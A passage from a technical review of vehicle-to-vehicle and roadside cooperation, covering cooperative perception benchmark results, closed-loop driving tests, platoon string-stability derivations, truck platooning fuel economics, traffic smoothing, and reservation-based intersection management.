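Their own first attempt on V2X-Real found a gain of only 1.6 points. They had merged all objects into one class, which consisted mostly of cars, the easiest objects to detect. They had also ignored objects more than 76.8 metres away, whereas the official test extends to 100 metres, and this excluded distant objects that only another observer could detect. Because they had trained that model on part of the data, it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the change in test rules.

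In the simulator, adding the roadside unit to the vehicles sharing data raised average precision only from 94.7% to 94.8%. The ego vehicle alone reached 88.4%. The simulated streets contained so many equipped cars that they had usually detected whatever the unit could add. Beyond 30 metres from the ego vehicle, the unit's contribution rose to 1.2 points. The overall figure might understate the value of roadside units in a city where few cars are equipped.

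Zhao and colleagues also added position errors of up to 0.6 metres to the simulated data, which lowered average precision from about 90% to 85%. A correction that used the roadside unit's exactly known position recovered only about one point. When they added strong random noise to one sender's features, precision fell by only 0.7 points, because other vehicles had detected the same objects. Removing that sender altogether was no better. Filters meant to exclude untrustworthy senders lowered precision by 13 to 21 points, since they mostly discarded good data. On a real street with one or two senders, there would be fewer good reports to compensate for a bad one. Random noise is also much easier to withstand than data falsified to mislead the receiver.

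### The seventeen-fold advantage

Roadside units might help most where no other connected car is nearby, as will often be the case in the early years. Zhao and colleagues tested this on V2X-Real by comparing the points a roadside unit added with and without another connected car in range.

| Frames compared | Gain without a connected car nearby | Gain with at least one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
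| Validation data | 3.4 | 0.2 | about 17 |
| Test data, with more scenes | 5.9 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| One test scene with both situations | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Test data, fully trained model | 3.8 | 0.5 | 7.6 |

In the first row, the gain from roadside units is seventeen times as large when the ego vehicle has no other partner, but this may partly reflect how far away the objects were. The frames without a connected car came from different scenes, with objects 42 metres away on average instead of 30, and roadside units can add more at longer distances whether or not another car is present. The ratio also divides by a gain of just 0.2 points, so a tiny change in that gain would change the ratio greatly.

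With more scenes, the ratio fell to 3.3, and within a single scene it fell to 1.7, though that comparison used fewer than 80 frames of each type. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the ratio does not exceed four on any reading of the test data, but their own figures for the fully trained model show gains of 3.8 and 0.5 points, a ratio of 7.6. The ratio stays below four only if each gain is measured as a percentage of the score before it. The roadside unit still helps more when no connected car is nearby, but these data cannot establish how much more.

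The ego vehicle also had a partner to cooperate with less often in V2X-Real's validation data than in its test data. In the validation data, 27% of the 717 frames had no partner within 70 metres, and only 43% had a roadside unit in range. In the test data, 7 of 1,253 frames had no partner. Both sets differ greatly from ordinary traffic, because the researchers sent the equipped vehicles out together. On a real corridor that Zhao and colleagues cite, about 6% of vehicles were connected, so most drives would be more like the validation frames without a partner than those with one.

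### From detection to driving

All of these scores come from recordings, in which the ego vehicle follows the same path whatever the software detects. *Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that such tests miss much of the benefit, for example when a vehicle brakes in time because a roadside unit reported a hidden pedestrian. To measure such benefits, researchers run closed-loop tests, in which the software drives and its decisions change what happens next.

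Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, ran both kinds of test and sorted the errors of cooperative systems into six types. An object can be missed, misplaced or invented, and in each case cooperation either introduces the error or fails to correct it. For example, cooperation introduces an error if the ego vehicle detects a cyclist but loses her after merging the data, and fails to correct one if she is missing both before and after the merge. In most of the recorded tests, failures to correct were more common. Results also depended heavily on the sensors used, with V2X-ViT reaching an average precision of 96% when all vehicles used lidar and 60% when they used cameras.

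Guo and colleagues ran the driving tests in the simulator CARLA. From 32 routes, they kept those that the driving software completed without a violation when given perfect information about its surroundings. A simulated roadside unit was always available 12 metres ahead of the car. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each violation. Hitting another vehicle, for example, multiplies the score by 0.6, so a car that finishes the route after one such crash scores 60.

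Using V2X-ViT instead of single-vehicle perception raised the software's score from 69.1 to 81.0 and reduced the share of routes with a collision from 36.8% to 26.3%. When Guo and colleagues delayed the roadside unit's data, the V2X-ViT score fell to 65.1 and the collision rate rose to 42.1%, both worse than with single-vehicle perception.

These percentages correspond to very few crashes. Guo and colleagues do not state how many routes remained after the selection, but 19 is the only number up to 32 that fits their figures. The table uses 19 to convert the percentages to counts. Each cell gives the driving score, followed by the number of routes with a collision.

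| Perception | Normal | Delayed data | Position and heading errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle alone | 69.1 (7) | unaffected | unaffected |
| Early fusion | 77.1 (5) | 72.9 (6) | 64.2 (8) |
| F-Cooper | 75.9 (6) | 71.2 (6) | 62.5 (8) |
| V2X-ViT | 81.0 (5) | 65.1 (8) | 77.2 (5) |
| Late fusion | 78.9 (5) | 71.2 (7) | 74.3 (6) |

V2X-ViT avoided a collision on two more routes than the ego vehicle alone, but on three fewer routes with the delay than without it. Differences this small could easily be chance. Researchers would need about 300 routes for each system to reliably detect a real fall from 37% to 26%. The pattern across systems is a little more convincing, since all four scored higher than the ego vehicle alone under normal conditions. Only late fusion still did so under both kinds of disturbance.

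The delay was also severe. Guo and colleagues added between 500 and 1,000 milliseconds, while a direct message typically takes about 150 milliseconds from measurement to planner. A car at 50 km/h travels 7 to 14 metres in the added time. The result therefore applies to a poor mobile connection or a long run of lost messages, but not to a direct link that is working well. V2X-ViT was affected most, although Zhang and colleagues list it among the methods designed to compensate for delay. The position errors, at up to 0.6 metres, were smaller than those of an ordinary satellite receiver.

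A later study in the same simulator, *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026), found a different ranking. It ran each of 85 combinations of route and traffic scenario once. One driving system scored 55.8 without messages, 52.0 with V2X-ViT, 50.8 with F-Cooper and 63.2 with late fusion. TCP, a different driving system that used no messages, scored higher than any of these, at 66.7, but it was very cautious and got stuck or ran out of time on 41 of the 85 runs.

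### Teaching a car to use the messages

Li and colleagues suggest why additional information may not improve driving. Many driving systems learn by imitating an expert driver, and the training data contain few cases where a message should have changed the expert's decision. The expert in their simulator braked 7,158 times. The ego vehicle's own sensors could detect the cause in 97.7% of these cases, and the expert never braked for a road user ahead that only the roadside unit had detected. A network trained on such data can imitate the expert well while ignoring the messages.

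In their own system, the learned driver therefore proposes many paths and speeds using only the car's own sensors, not the messages. A separate program predicts how all nearby road users will move, including those that only the roadside unit has reported, and estimates the chance that each proposal is safe. If the driver's first choice has at least a 70% chance of being safe, the car follows it. Otherwise the car takes the most similar proposal that meets that threshold, usually the same path at a lower speed.

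The driver alone scored 57.6. Adding the safety check without any messages raised the score to 62.9, and adding the roadside unit's detections raised it to 70.7. So 40% of the improvement came without V2X. The detections added 7.8 points, but the 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from 0.3 to 15.5.

Li and colleagues also measured how much earlier the roadside unit warned of danger. On 303 occasions, the driver's choice was too risky because of a road user that only the unit had reported. In 73% of these cases, the ego vehicle's own sensors confirmed the danger within six seconds of the message, typically after 1.4 seconds. A car at 30 km/h travels 12 metres in 1.4 seconds, which is more than it needs to stop with hard braking.

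A harder test removed every pedestrian from the ego vehicle's sensor data in 72 short scenarios. The driver alone had a collision in 50 of them. With the roadside unit and the safety check, it had collisions in 19, compared with 17 when the sensors worked normally. This is good evidence that the system uses the messages when it needs them. But the tests assumed perfect communication, and no real vehicle loses sight of all pedestrians while still detecting everything else.

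### Why better scores need not mean fewer crashes

In average precision, finding a parked car 80 metres away counts the same as finding a child about to step into the road. The metric also ignores the direction of an error, although a box placed half a metre too far away may make the vehicle brake too late, while one placed half a metre too close makes it brake slightly early. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores with collision rates in simulated driving. Ignoring the sign, the correlation with collision rate was 0.70 for average precision and 0.93 for a score designed around safety.

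They then examined cooperative perception at a real intersection near Munich, using a measure that penalises detection boxes placed too far from the ego vehicle. For a car with cameras and lidar, adding roadside sensors raised this measure from 60.9% to 68.4%. With lidar alone, it rose only from 55.1% to 55.8%, although ordinary average precision rose by 10.5 points. With the roadside data, the system made fewer false detections and found more objects, but tended to place them slightly too far from the car.

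This evaluation probably understates what cooperation can do, because Liao and colleagues left out objects that were completely hidden from the ego vehicle. These are the objects it most needs others to report. The gains they found are for objects it could have detected, at least in part, by itself.

Liao and colleagues also estimate crashes at a busy intersection. They start from 11 a year with human drivers, assume that automated vehicles would halve this to 5.5, and calculate that cooperative perception would reduce it to 2.7. They acknowledge that the estimate rests on strong assumptions, but a more serious problem is that their formula converts detection scores into crashes using the random year-to-year variation in crash numbers, which is unrelated to sensor quality. By the same formula, the reduction would be 26% instead of 51% at an intersection with four times as many crashes. The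 estimate is therefore not a sound basis for deciding whether to install roadside sensors.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) use recordings of real traffic to work out who was hidden from whom and for how long. They calculate the risk of each period of occlusion by adding up its moments, giving more weight to those when the two road users are close together and moving fast relative to each other. A car hidden for three seconds on the far side of a junction may therefore count for less than a cyclist hidden for half a second beside a turning lorry.

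On this measure, ordinary V2V sharing reduced the risk substantially only once 75% to 90% of vehicles were equipped. Wang and colleagues measure the risk to everyone, and under ordinary sharing a vehicle without V2X equipment receives no warnings, however many others are observing the road. The result is therefore compatible with the idea that a few observers can reveal many road users. When they assumed that unequipped vehicles could also receive warnings, equipping 25% of vehicles reduced the risk more than equipping 75% had before. Those vehicles would still need some kind of receiver, so the result supports fitting cheap receivers widely. A robotaxi operator controls whether its own vehicles have receivers, so it needs only enough observers around them.

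Neither measure shows whether the ego vehicle would have slowed down for the hidden area anyway. If it would have, earlier detection may save a little time rather than prevent a crash.

### Trials with real cars

Few researchers have used shared detections to control a real vehicle. Qu and colleagues at Toyota InfoTech Labs fitted two Toyota minivans with lidar, satellite positioning and prototype V2V radios. They drove the minivans through turns and crossings where buildings and other obstacles blocked the view. One minivan detected a third vehicle hidden from the other minivan and sent it that vehicle's position. The receiving minivan used the same planning software with and without these messages.

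| Measure | Own sensors only | With shared detections |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest predicted time to a collision | 2.05 s | 6.62 s |
| Braking needed to avoid a collision | 0.31 m/s² | 0.06 m/s² |
| Closest distance to the conflict zone | 2.0 m | 4.1 m |
| Planning steps that broke a safety rule | 18% | 2% |

Sensor data took an average of 89 milliseconds to pass through detection, transmission and planning. The trial therefore shows that an object list small enough for today's radios can reach a real car in time to change how it drives. It also avoids the main weakness of the simulations, since the positioning errors and radio delays were real.

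It provides much less evidence about crashes. There were no collisions in either condition, and the safety rules included keeping a minimum distance, so a violation was not necessarily a near miss. Qu and colleagues do not report how many runs they made. The car relying on its own sensors had only a lidar, and its planner set the speed from the map, the bends in the road and the objects it had detected. The planner's published equations include nothing that would slow the car because a corner was blind.

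A fairer comparison would start with a vehicle equipped like a current robotaxi, with overlapping cameras, lidars and radars, and software that keeps track of a pedestrian who disappears behind a van. That vehicle would approach blind corners slowly enough to stop. The cooperative vehicle would have the same sensors and planner, plus messages with realistic delays, losses and position errors. The researchers would choose routes at random, not for their poor views, and would vary the share of vehicles equipped to communicate down to a few per cent. They would count needless braking and journey time as well as collisions.

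In such a trial, the number of crashes might hardly differ. At the blind corner described earlier, the vehicle without messages can stay safe by slowing down, which delays it by about a second and a half. The vehicle with messages could keep its speed if a roadside unit reliably watched the whole side road and could confirm that it was empty. An ordinary list of detected objects cannot confirm this, because an empty list may mean either that the road is clear or that the observer's view was blocked.

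## Platooning: following closely in a line

In a platoon, vehicles follow one another closely while software controls their speed. The ego vehicle's radar has a clear view of the vehicle directly ahead and can measure its distance and speed many times a second. Messages between vehicles are still useful because radar can detect braking only once the vehicle ahead has begun to slow. This delay of a few tenths of a second hardly matters at an ordinary following distance but can cause a collision at 6 or 7 metres.

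Engineers usually express following distance as a time gap, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the following vehicle's speed. At 80 km/h, a gap of 1.5 seconds is 33 metres and a gap of 0.3 seconds is 6.7 metres. Adaptive cruise control (ACC), which most new car models offer, keeps a chosen time gap using onboard sensors. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) also uses messages from vehicles ahead and can keep a shorter gap. Trucks save fuel by driving in each other's slipstream, and short gaps let a road carry more traffic. At 80 km/h, a lane carries about 2,100 cars an hour with gaps of 1.5 seconds and about 4,500 with gaps of 0.6 seconds.

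### Why radar detects braking late

When a truck driver presses the brake pedal, compressed air takes a few tenths of a second to build up pressure at the wheels. The radar on the truck behind may need another 0.2 seconds to distinguish braking from measurement noise, so half a second can pass before that truck begins to apply its brakes. Its brakes then take the same few tenths of a second to build up pressure.

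If the truck ahead transmits a braking command when its driver presses the pedal, and the follower receives it a tenth of a second later, brake pressure builds in both trucks almost together. The follower's brake delay no longer puts it at a disadvantage, because the truck ahead has the same delay.

### The time gap and string stability

Late reactions also cause problems in gentle driving. If the first car in a line slows slightly, the second responds late and has to slow a little more to restore its gap. The third has to slow even more, and far enough back the traffic stops. A line of vehicles is string stable if a speed disturbance does not grow as it passes from each vehicle to the next.

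Whether a line is string stable depends on the rule that each vehicle follows. Most ACC systems use a constant time gap:

desired distance = d + h × own speed

Here d is the distance at standstill, usually a few metres, and h is the time gap. The software then calculates an acceleration from two errors:

command = kᵥ × (speed of vehicle ahead − own speed) + kₚ × (actual distance − desired distance)

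The gains kᵥ and kₚ set how strongly the vehicle reacts to each error. The engine or brakes carry out the command after a lag of τ seconds. Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2025), in *Parasitic actuation lag limits the minimum employable time headway*, work out how large h must be for a given lag.

Suppose the speed of the vehicle ahead rises and falls smoothly at a rate ω. The follower's speed then rises and falls at the same rate, and the line is string stable if the follower's swing is never the larger of the two, whatever the rate. With γ standing for kᵥ + h × kₚ, the rule above turns this requirement into

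ω² + γ² − kᵥ² − 2γω sin(τω) − 2kₚ cos(τω) ≥ 0

Since sin(τω) is less than τω and a cosine never exceeds 1, the inequality holds at every rate if

γ ≤ 1/(2τ) and γ² ≥ kᵥ² + 2kₚ

The limit on the left comes from fast fluctuations. A vehicle whose brakes respond late will overreact to these if its gains are too high. The limit on the right comes from slow fluctuations, where gains that are too low let the error build up. Writing out γ² in full and dividing by 2kₚ turns the right-hand limit into

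h × kᵥ + ½ × h² × kₚ ≥ 1

The product h × γ equals h × kᵥ + h² × kₚ, which is larger than the left side of this line, so γ must be greater than 1/h. But γ can't exceed 1/(2τ) either. Both are possible only if 1/h is less than 1/(2τ), which means

h > 2τ

If a car's brakes and engine take half a second to respond, its ACC time gap must exceed one second. At 90 km/h, that is more than 25 metres, plus the standstill distance. Better radar does not lower this limit, because the derivation already assumes perfect and instant measurements.

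### How messages shorten the gap, and delay lengthens it

In CACC, the vehicle ahead also sends its acceleration by radio, and the follower adds kₐ times that acceleration to its own command. Ma and colleagues show that the minimum time gap falls to

h > 2τ / (1 + kₐ)

The gain kₐ has to stay below 1, or the follower would amplify the fastest fluctuations. With a lag of half a second and kₐ at 0.5, the minimum time gap falls from 1 second to 0.67. It falls further if the follower also receives messages from vehicles beyond the one ahead. With three senders and the same total weight on their accelerations, the formula gives 0.33 seconds.

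These figures assume that messages arrive instantly. If the acceleration arrives θ seconds late, repeating the derivation gives

h > 2(τ + kₐθ) / (1 + kₐ)

| Message delay | Minimum time gap | Distance at 90 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 s | 16.7 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.73 s | 18.3 m |
| 0.3 s | 0.87 s | 21.7 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.00 s | 25.0 m |

The table again uses a lag of half a second and kₐ at 0.5. If the message delay equals the vehicle's own lag, the message brings no benefit, since the minimum time gap returns to the ACC value. Jeroen Ploeg and colleagues, who developed CACC at the Dutch research institute TNO, likewise found that the minimum gap rises with message delay. A delay of 0.14 seconds, the average for DSRC from measurement to planner, raises the minimum time gap here by about a tenth of a second.

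As kₐ approaches 1, the formula approaches τ + θ. Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles*, cite the same limit from earlier theory and describe how to go below it. If the vehicle ahead sends its commanded acceleration instead of its measured acceleration, an identical follower can carry out the same commands and copy its movements θ seconds later, so a time gap of θ is enough. Real vehicles differ in weight, engine and gearbox, so most of the engineering goes into making them respond alike.

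### Production cars on the road

The ACC systems on sale fall well short of the theory. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) reviews two decades of simulations and road tests. In the best-known test, Gunter and colleagues drove seven ACC models for more than 1,200 miles and found all of them string unstable at every setting. When they put eight vehicles in a line, a 6 mph (10 km/h) drop in speed at the front grew to 19 mph (31 km/h) at the back, and the last car slowed below its ACC's minimum operating speed. Each car made the disturbance about 18% larger. At that rate, the same initial drop would bring traffic travelling at 100 km/h to a complete stop after about 14 followers.

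Slow responses explain much of this. In tests of five cars from four manufacturers at a Swedish proving ground, reaction times ranged from 1.7 to 2.5 seconds. If all of that time counts as lag, string stability would require a time gap of 3.4 to 5 seconds, but the international standard for ACC provides for gaps of 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the slow responses to manufacturers' preference for a smooth ride, since a system that reacts quickly to every change of speed is uncomfortable.

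Early simulations had produced much more promising results. One predicted that jams would almost vanish if a fifth of cars had a suitable ACC system, but it assumed cars that react far faster than those manufacturers later sold. On public roads in the Netherlands, Knoop and colleagues drove seven ACC cars in a line for almost 500 kilometres and found that lines of more than three or four became too unstable. Other drivers also kept cutting in.

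CACC has outperformed ACC wherever researchers have compared them. In 2010, Bu and colleagues reduced the time gap to 0.6 seconds with CACC, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 seconds for ordinary ACC. Milanés and Shladover (2014) fitted four production cars with both systems and found that disturbances grew along the line with ACC but shrank with CACC. Because the cars were the same, the difference came from the messages and the software that used them, though a test with four cars shows little about how much longer lines would behave.

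The shortest string-stable gap that Massow and colleagues found in a road test is 0.25 seconds, or 5.6 metres at 80 km/h. That gap required identical cars, 25 messages a second and a message delay of only 0.04 seconds. The record for a line of different models is 0.3 seconds.

String stability may not require a radio. An ACC system with a lag of 0.4 seconds could be string stable at a gap of just over 0.8 seconds, the shortest in the standard. Korbmacher and colleagues recommend improving the onboard software because they doubt that CACC will be widespread soon. That would not help much at gaps of half a second or less, since few cars respond within a quarter of a second.

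### An emergency stop at 80 km/h

String stability concerns small changes of speed, but a platoon must also be able to make an emergency stop without a collision. Two trucks travelling at 80 km/h with a gap of 0.3 seconds are 6.7 metres apart. If both brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by their speed multiplied by the follower's delay. A delay of 0.1 seconds shortens the gap by 2.2 metres, so the trucks stop 4.5 metres apart. A delay of 0.5 seconds would shorten it by 11.1 metres, so the follower hits the truck in front. With equal braking, the follower avoids a collision only if its delay is no longer than its time gap.

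Vehicles in a platoon rarely brake equally hard, because load, tyres and wear all affect braking. If the leader slows at 6 metres per second squared and the follower can manage only 5, then from 80 km/h the leader needs 41.2 metres to stop and the follower needs 49.4. The gap between them shrinks by 8.2 metres even if both start braking at the same instant.

| Follower's delay | Gap lost with equal brakes | Gap lost with weaker brakes behind |
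|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2.2 m | 10.5 m |
| 0.3 s | 6.7 m | 14.9 m |
| 0.5 s | 11.1 m | 19.3 m |

Once braking has begun, communication cannot make up the 8.2 metres. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the trucks would need a gap of at least 0.47 seconds. Operators can avoid the problem by putting the truck with the strongest brakes at the back, which requires the trucks to exchange data on their loads and brakes before they form a platoon. Alternatively, the leader can limit its braking to 5 metres per second squared, but it then needs an extra 8.2 metres to stop, and an obstacle ahead may not leave that much room.

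Collisions at such short gaps tend to be mild, because the vehicles have little time to reach very different speeds. With equal brakes and a delay of half a second, the follower hits the leader at a relative speed of 11 km/h. With the weaker brakes and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the relative speed is 13 km/h. Such an impact might only damage a bumper, but two loaded trucks that touch while braking can lose control.

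String-stable controllers can still allow a collision. Böhm, Schöneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Variable Time Headway for Graceful Degradation*, point out that swings in speed can shrink from one vehicle to the next even while a gap briefly closes to zero. To rule this out, they also require that the follower's response not overshoot. *Safe and Stable Connected Cruise Control for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2024) considers an automated car behind a connected, human-driven one that stops suddenly, and finds that no choice of gains keeps the automated car safe if the lag exceeds a critical value.

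### When the messages stop

When a CACC vehicle stops receiving messages, its following gap is too short for ACC. *Robust model predictive cooperative adaptive cruise control subject to V2V impairments* estimates that the acceleration received by radio can account for about 80% of the follower's control action. Without that data, the follower needs a longer gap, which takes time to open.

Suppose the follower is travelling at 80 km/h and has to widen its gap from 0.3 seconds to 1 second, which adds 15.6 metres. If it slows at a gentle 1 metre per second squared and then speeds up at the same rate, this takes about 8 seconds and its speed dips by 14 km/h. For most of that time, an emergency stop by the vehicle ahead could cause a collision. If every link in a line of four vehicles fails at once, the last vehicle has to drop back three times as far, which takes almost 14 seconds. The designer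 therefore has to allow for lost messages when choosing the normal gap.

In 2015, Ploeg and colleagues proposed one intermediate step between CACC and ACC, a degraded form of CACC for when messages stop arriving. The follower estimates the acceleration of the vehicle ahead from its own sensors and uses that in place of the message. The estimate is later and less accurate than a message, but it allows a shorter gap than plain ACC.

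Böhm and colleagues lengthen the gap gradually as the link gets slower. In their system, each vehicle follows a virtual vehicle, calculated from the two vehicles ahead. A vehicle that takes 1.2 seconds to adapt to a change of speed can drive only 0.8 seconds behind the next one if it gives equal weight to the vehicle ahead and the one beyond, because it then has 1.2 seconds' notice on average. If messages slow down, it first shifts weight towards the further vehicle, until all the weight is there at a message delay of 0.4 seconds. Beyond that, the gap has to grow, reaching 1 second at a delay of 0.6 seconds.

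They tested this on four one-tenth-scale model vehicles with artificial delays, and the gap lengthened and shortened as intended. The models moved at no more than about 1 metre per second and lacked the air resistance and gearboxes of real vehicles. The mathematics guarantees that the vehicles do not collide once the gaps have settled, but not while the gaps are changing. The system still needs a way to tell a lasting slowdown of the link from a brief one, or it would keep changing the gap unnecessarily.

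A follower that depends so heavily on one sender is also vulnerable if the acceleration it receives is false.

### Fuel savings and Daimler's withdrawal

At motorway speeds, a large part of a truck's fuel goes into pushing air aside. A truck close behind another meets less air resistance, and the lead truck benefits a little too, because the follower reduces the suction behind the lead truck's trailer. SARTRE, a European project that ended in 2012, tested platooning with a line of two trucks and three cars. Peloton Technology, a Californian company, linked pairs of trucks by V2V radio, with a driver steering each one. The company took part in a road test in Utah in 2013, and the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory later tested its trucks on a track.

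| Test | Gap | Saving in front | Saving behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARTRE | 5–15 m | up to 8% | up to 16% |
| Peloton, Utah | 11 m | 4.5% | 10% |
| Peloton, test track | 6–23 m | up to 5.3% | 2.8–9.7% |

The leading truck on the test track saved more fuel as the gap got shorter. The follower's savings varied less predictably with the gap because, at short gaps, so little air reached its radiator that the engine's cooling fan sometimes switched on. In runs where the fan stayed off, the follower saved between 8.4% and 9.7%. The two trucks combined saved at most 6.4%.

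In January 2019, Daimler, then the world's largest truck maker, announced that it had found no business case for platooning on long American routes. Even under perfect conditions, its trucks had saved less fuel than expected. They lost part of that saving whenever traffic separated them, because the follower had to accelerate to catch up. New American trucks are also more streamlined than older ones, so there is less drag to remove. Daimler invested in self-driving trucks instead.

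A rough calculation supports that decision. A truck that covers 120,000 kilometres a year at 30 litres per 100 kilometres uses 36,000 litres. If a pair saves an average of 7% while platooning and can platoon for half the distance, each truck saves 1,260 litres a year, or about €1,900 at €1.50 a litre. The operator has to use this money to pay for the equipment and any time one truck spends waiting for another. Removing one driver would save many times as much.

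ENSEMBLE, a later European project, set out to let trucks of different makes platoon together, which they could not yet do. In 2021, it drove a platoon of trucks from the main European manufacturers on public roads near Barcelona. The version meant for early use had a driver responsible in every cab and kept a gap of about 1.5 seconds. At 80 km/h that is 33 metres, too far for a following truck to gain much from the slipstream. Peloton also closed in 2021.

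### Platoons without drivers in every cab

Since then, platooning projects have mostly tried to reduce the number of drivers needed, by having trucks without a person in them follow one that has a person. In February 2021, a Japanese government project ran three trucks about 9 metres apart at 80 km/h on the Shin-Tomei Expressway, with nobody in the driver's seat of the second and third. In China, the self-driving company Pony.ai announced in late 2025 a truck that it plans to run in groups of five, four of them driverless. It expects this to reduce the cost per kilometre by 29%. In the United States, EASE Logistics began hauling freight in 2025 with a linked pair of trucks on Interstate 70 in Ohio and Indiana, though both had drivers.

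In these platoons, the radio lets the trucks drive closer together and lets the following trucks rely on the human driver in front to deal with roadworks, police officers and anything else that might confuse software. Once a truck can drive the whole route by itself, the lead driver becomes an unnecessary expense, and platooning offers only the fuel savings that Daimler found too small.

Several companies are now close to that point or have reached it on short routes. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Einride Driverless Electric Trucks Begin Daily Freight Operations in Ohio* (2026), two of Einride's cabless electric trucks carry freight between EASE facilities in Marysville. Kodiak runs trucks between Dallas and Houston with an observer on board. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that the observers have not had to take control on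 that route and that Kodiak plans to remove them by the end of 2026.

It is unclear whether these trucks use V2V. They do not need it to keep an ordinary following distance, and so few trucks have the radios that one would rarely find another to follow. That could change if companies put hundreds of driverless trucks on the same few motorways. A fleet operator could then fit every truck with the same radio and software and dispatch them in pairs, without waiting for anyone else to buy the equipment. The fuel savings would still be modest, but the operator would not have to pay drivers while one truck waited for another.

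### Smoothing traffic with a few cars

Preventing stop-and-go waves can improve traffic flow, as can shortening gaps. These waves can form without any obstacle, as Sugiyama and colleagues showed in 2008 by having 22 people drive round a circular track. The drivers started at an even speed and spacing, but small variations soon grew into a wave, much as they do in a line of ACC cars.

Stern and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 21 cars, one of which could control its own speed without messages from the others. With that control off, waves formed as before. When it was on, the car aimed for the average speed of the traffic and let the gap in front of it grow and shrink. The cars ahead could slow and speed up again without forcing it to brake, so it passed on much less of the disturbance. This one car, 5% of the total, calmed the whole ring, and fuel use for all the cars fell by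 as much as 40%.

In some runs, the researchers gave the car its target speed. In another run, the car worked out a target from its own recent speed. The ring also made the task easier, since nobody could change lanes. On a motorway, other drivers move into a long gap, as Knoop's team found, and the controlled car has to drop back again.

In November 2022, the CIRCLES project tried the idea with 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Korbmacher and colleagues report that its controller, trained by trial and error in simulation, improved traffic flow and reduced stop-and-go waves. This is weaker evidence than the ring test, because motorway traffic varies from day to day and the researchers could not repeat the same rush hour without their cars.

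The CIRCLES test used V2X in the broad sense, although it is sometimes cited as proof that traffic smoothing needs no communication. A central server combined live traffic speeds from commercial suppliers with reports from the test cars, then sent each car a target speed over the mobile network. Each car's own sensors and software controlled the gap to the vehicle ahead, and the cars did not send messages directly to each other.

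The mobile network was fast enough for smoothing traffic. A car travelling at 100 km/h, 1 kilometre from the back of a jam, has about half a minute before it reaches the jam, even if the jam is growing towards it at 20 km/h, so a target speed received 2 seconds late is still useful. The smoothing experiments kept or lengthened the gaps between cars, so smoothing can recover capacity lost to stop-and-go waves but can't double the number of cars in a lane.

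### Pulling away from traffic lights

Massow and colleagues look for that extra capacity at low speeds. Cars waiting at a red light stand 2 or 3 metres apart, and the line stretches as they pull away. If they kept their standstill distance, more would get through each green light. Twenty cars, each 4.5 metres long and 3 metres apart, form a line of 147 metres, which passes a given point in 18 seconds at 30 km/h. If each car added a 1-second gap to that distance, the line would be 305 metres long and take 37 seconds to pass.

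When the car ahead accelerates, its message reaches the follower slightly late, so the gap has already grown by the time the follower starts to accelerate. To hold a constant distance, the follower must briefly accelerate harder than the car ahead, and the next car must accelerate harder still. A constant distance is therefore not string stable if each car receives messages only from the one ahead. Data from the platoon's leader would solve this, but the cars would have to identify a leader they may not be able to see, and messages from further away are more likely to get lost.

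The researchers accept the instability and limit the length of the platoon. Each car reports how many cars are in front of it, and the next car adds one. If the count exceeds the limit, the car switches to an ordinary time gap and starts a new platoon. The researchers also compare ways to reduce the extra acceleration, such as letting the gap stretch slightly while the cars speed up.

On production cars with petrol and hybrid engines, the system held gaps below 3 metres and kept the error below 20 centimetres as the cars pulled away. An earlier version had worked in simulation, but on real cars its error reached up to 2 metres, which is far too much at such distances. The new version uses the cars' existing sensors and a standard V2X radio, but it also needs the manufacturer's model of how the engine delivers torque. That makes it harder for anyone but the manufacturer to fit the system to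 cars already on the road, and the benefit is large only if most cars in the queue have it.

Such short gaps are also safe only at low speeds. If the front car brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the follower at 5, as in the truck example, with a delay of 0.1 seconds, the follower closes the gap by 2 metres in an emergency stop from 30 km/h and doesn't hit the car ahead. From 50 km/h it would need 4.6 metres, so it hits the car ahead. The cars would therefore have to widen their gaps as they speed up.

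## Intersections without stopping

Shorter gaps let more cars through each green light, but traffic on the crossing road still has to wait. If cars could time their arrival to within a fraction of a second, two crossing streams could pass through each other's gaps and few cars would need to stop. In most such schemes, each car obtains permission for an exact path and time before it reaches the junction.

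### How a car reserves its path

*A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) describes the best-known scheme. A computer at the junction, called the intersection manager, divides the road surface into a grid of tiles and records which car has reserved each tile at each moment. An approaching car requests a reservation by sending its expected arrival time and speed, its size, how hard it can accelerate and brake, and which way it will go.

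The manager then simulates the car's path through the junction in short time steps. At each step, it checks whether another car has reserved any of the tiles this car would cover, either at that moment or just before or after it. It first tries a path on which the car speeds up after entering, then one at constant speed. If either path is free, the manager reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation that fixes the entry time, the lanes and the acceleration. If neither is free, it rejects the request, and the car has to slow down and send a new one. No car may enter without a reservation. A car that can't arrive on time cancels its reservation, and a car that has crossed sends a final message so the manager can delete its record.

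Suppose two roads with one lane each way cross at a junction 7 metres square, which the manager divides into four tiles. Traffic drives on the right. Car A is heading north and car B west. Both are 4.5 metres long and travel at 14 metres per second (50 km/h), and their paths share only the north-east tile. The manager requires a margin of 0.2 seconds between cars on any tile. Car A asks to enter in 4 seconds and gets its reservation. Car B then asks to enter in 4.7 seconds. The table shows when each car would occupy each tile.

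| Tile | Car A | Car B, first request | Car B, second request |
|---|---|---|---|
| South-east | 4.00–4.57 s | – | – |
| North-east | 4.25–4.82 s | 4.70–5.27 s | 5.04–5.66 s |
| North-west | – | 4.95–5.52 s | 5.31–5.93 s |

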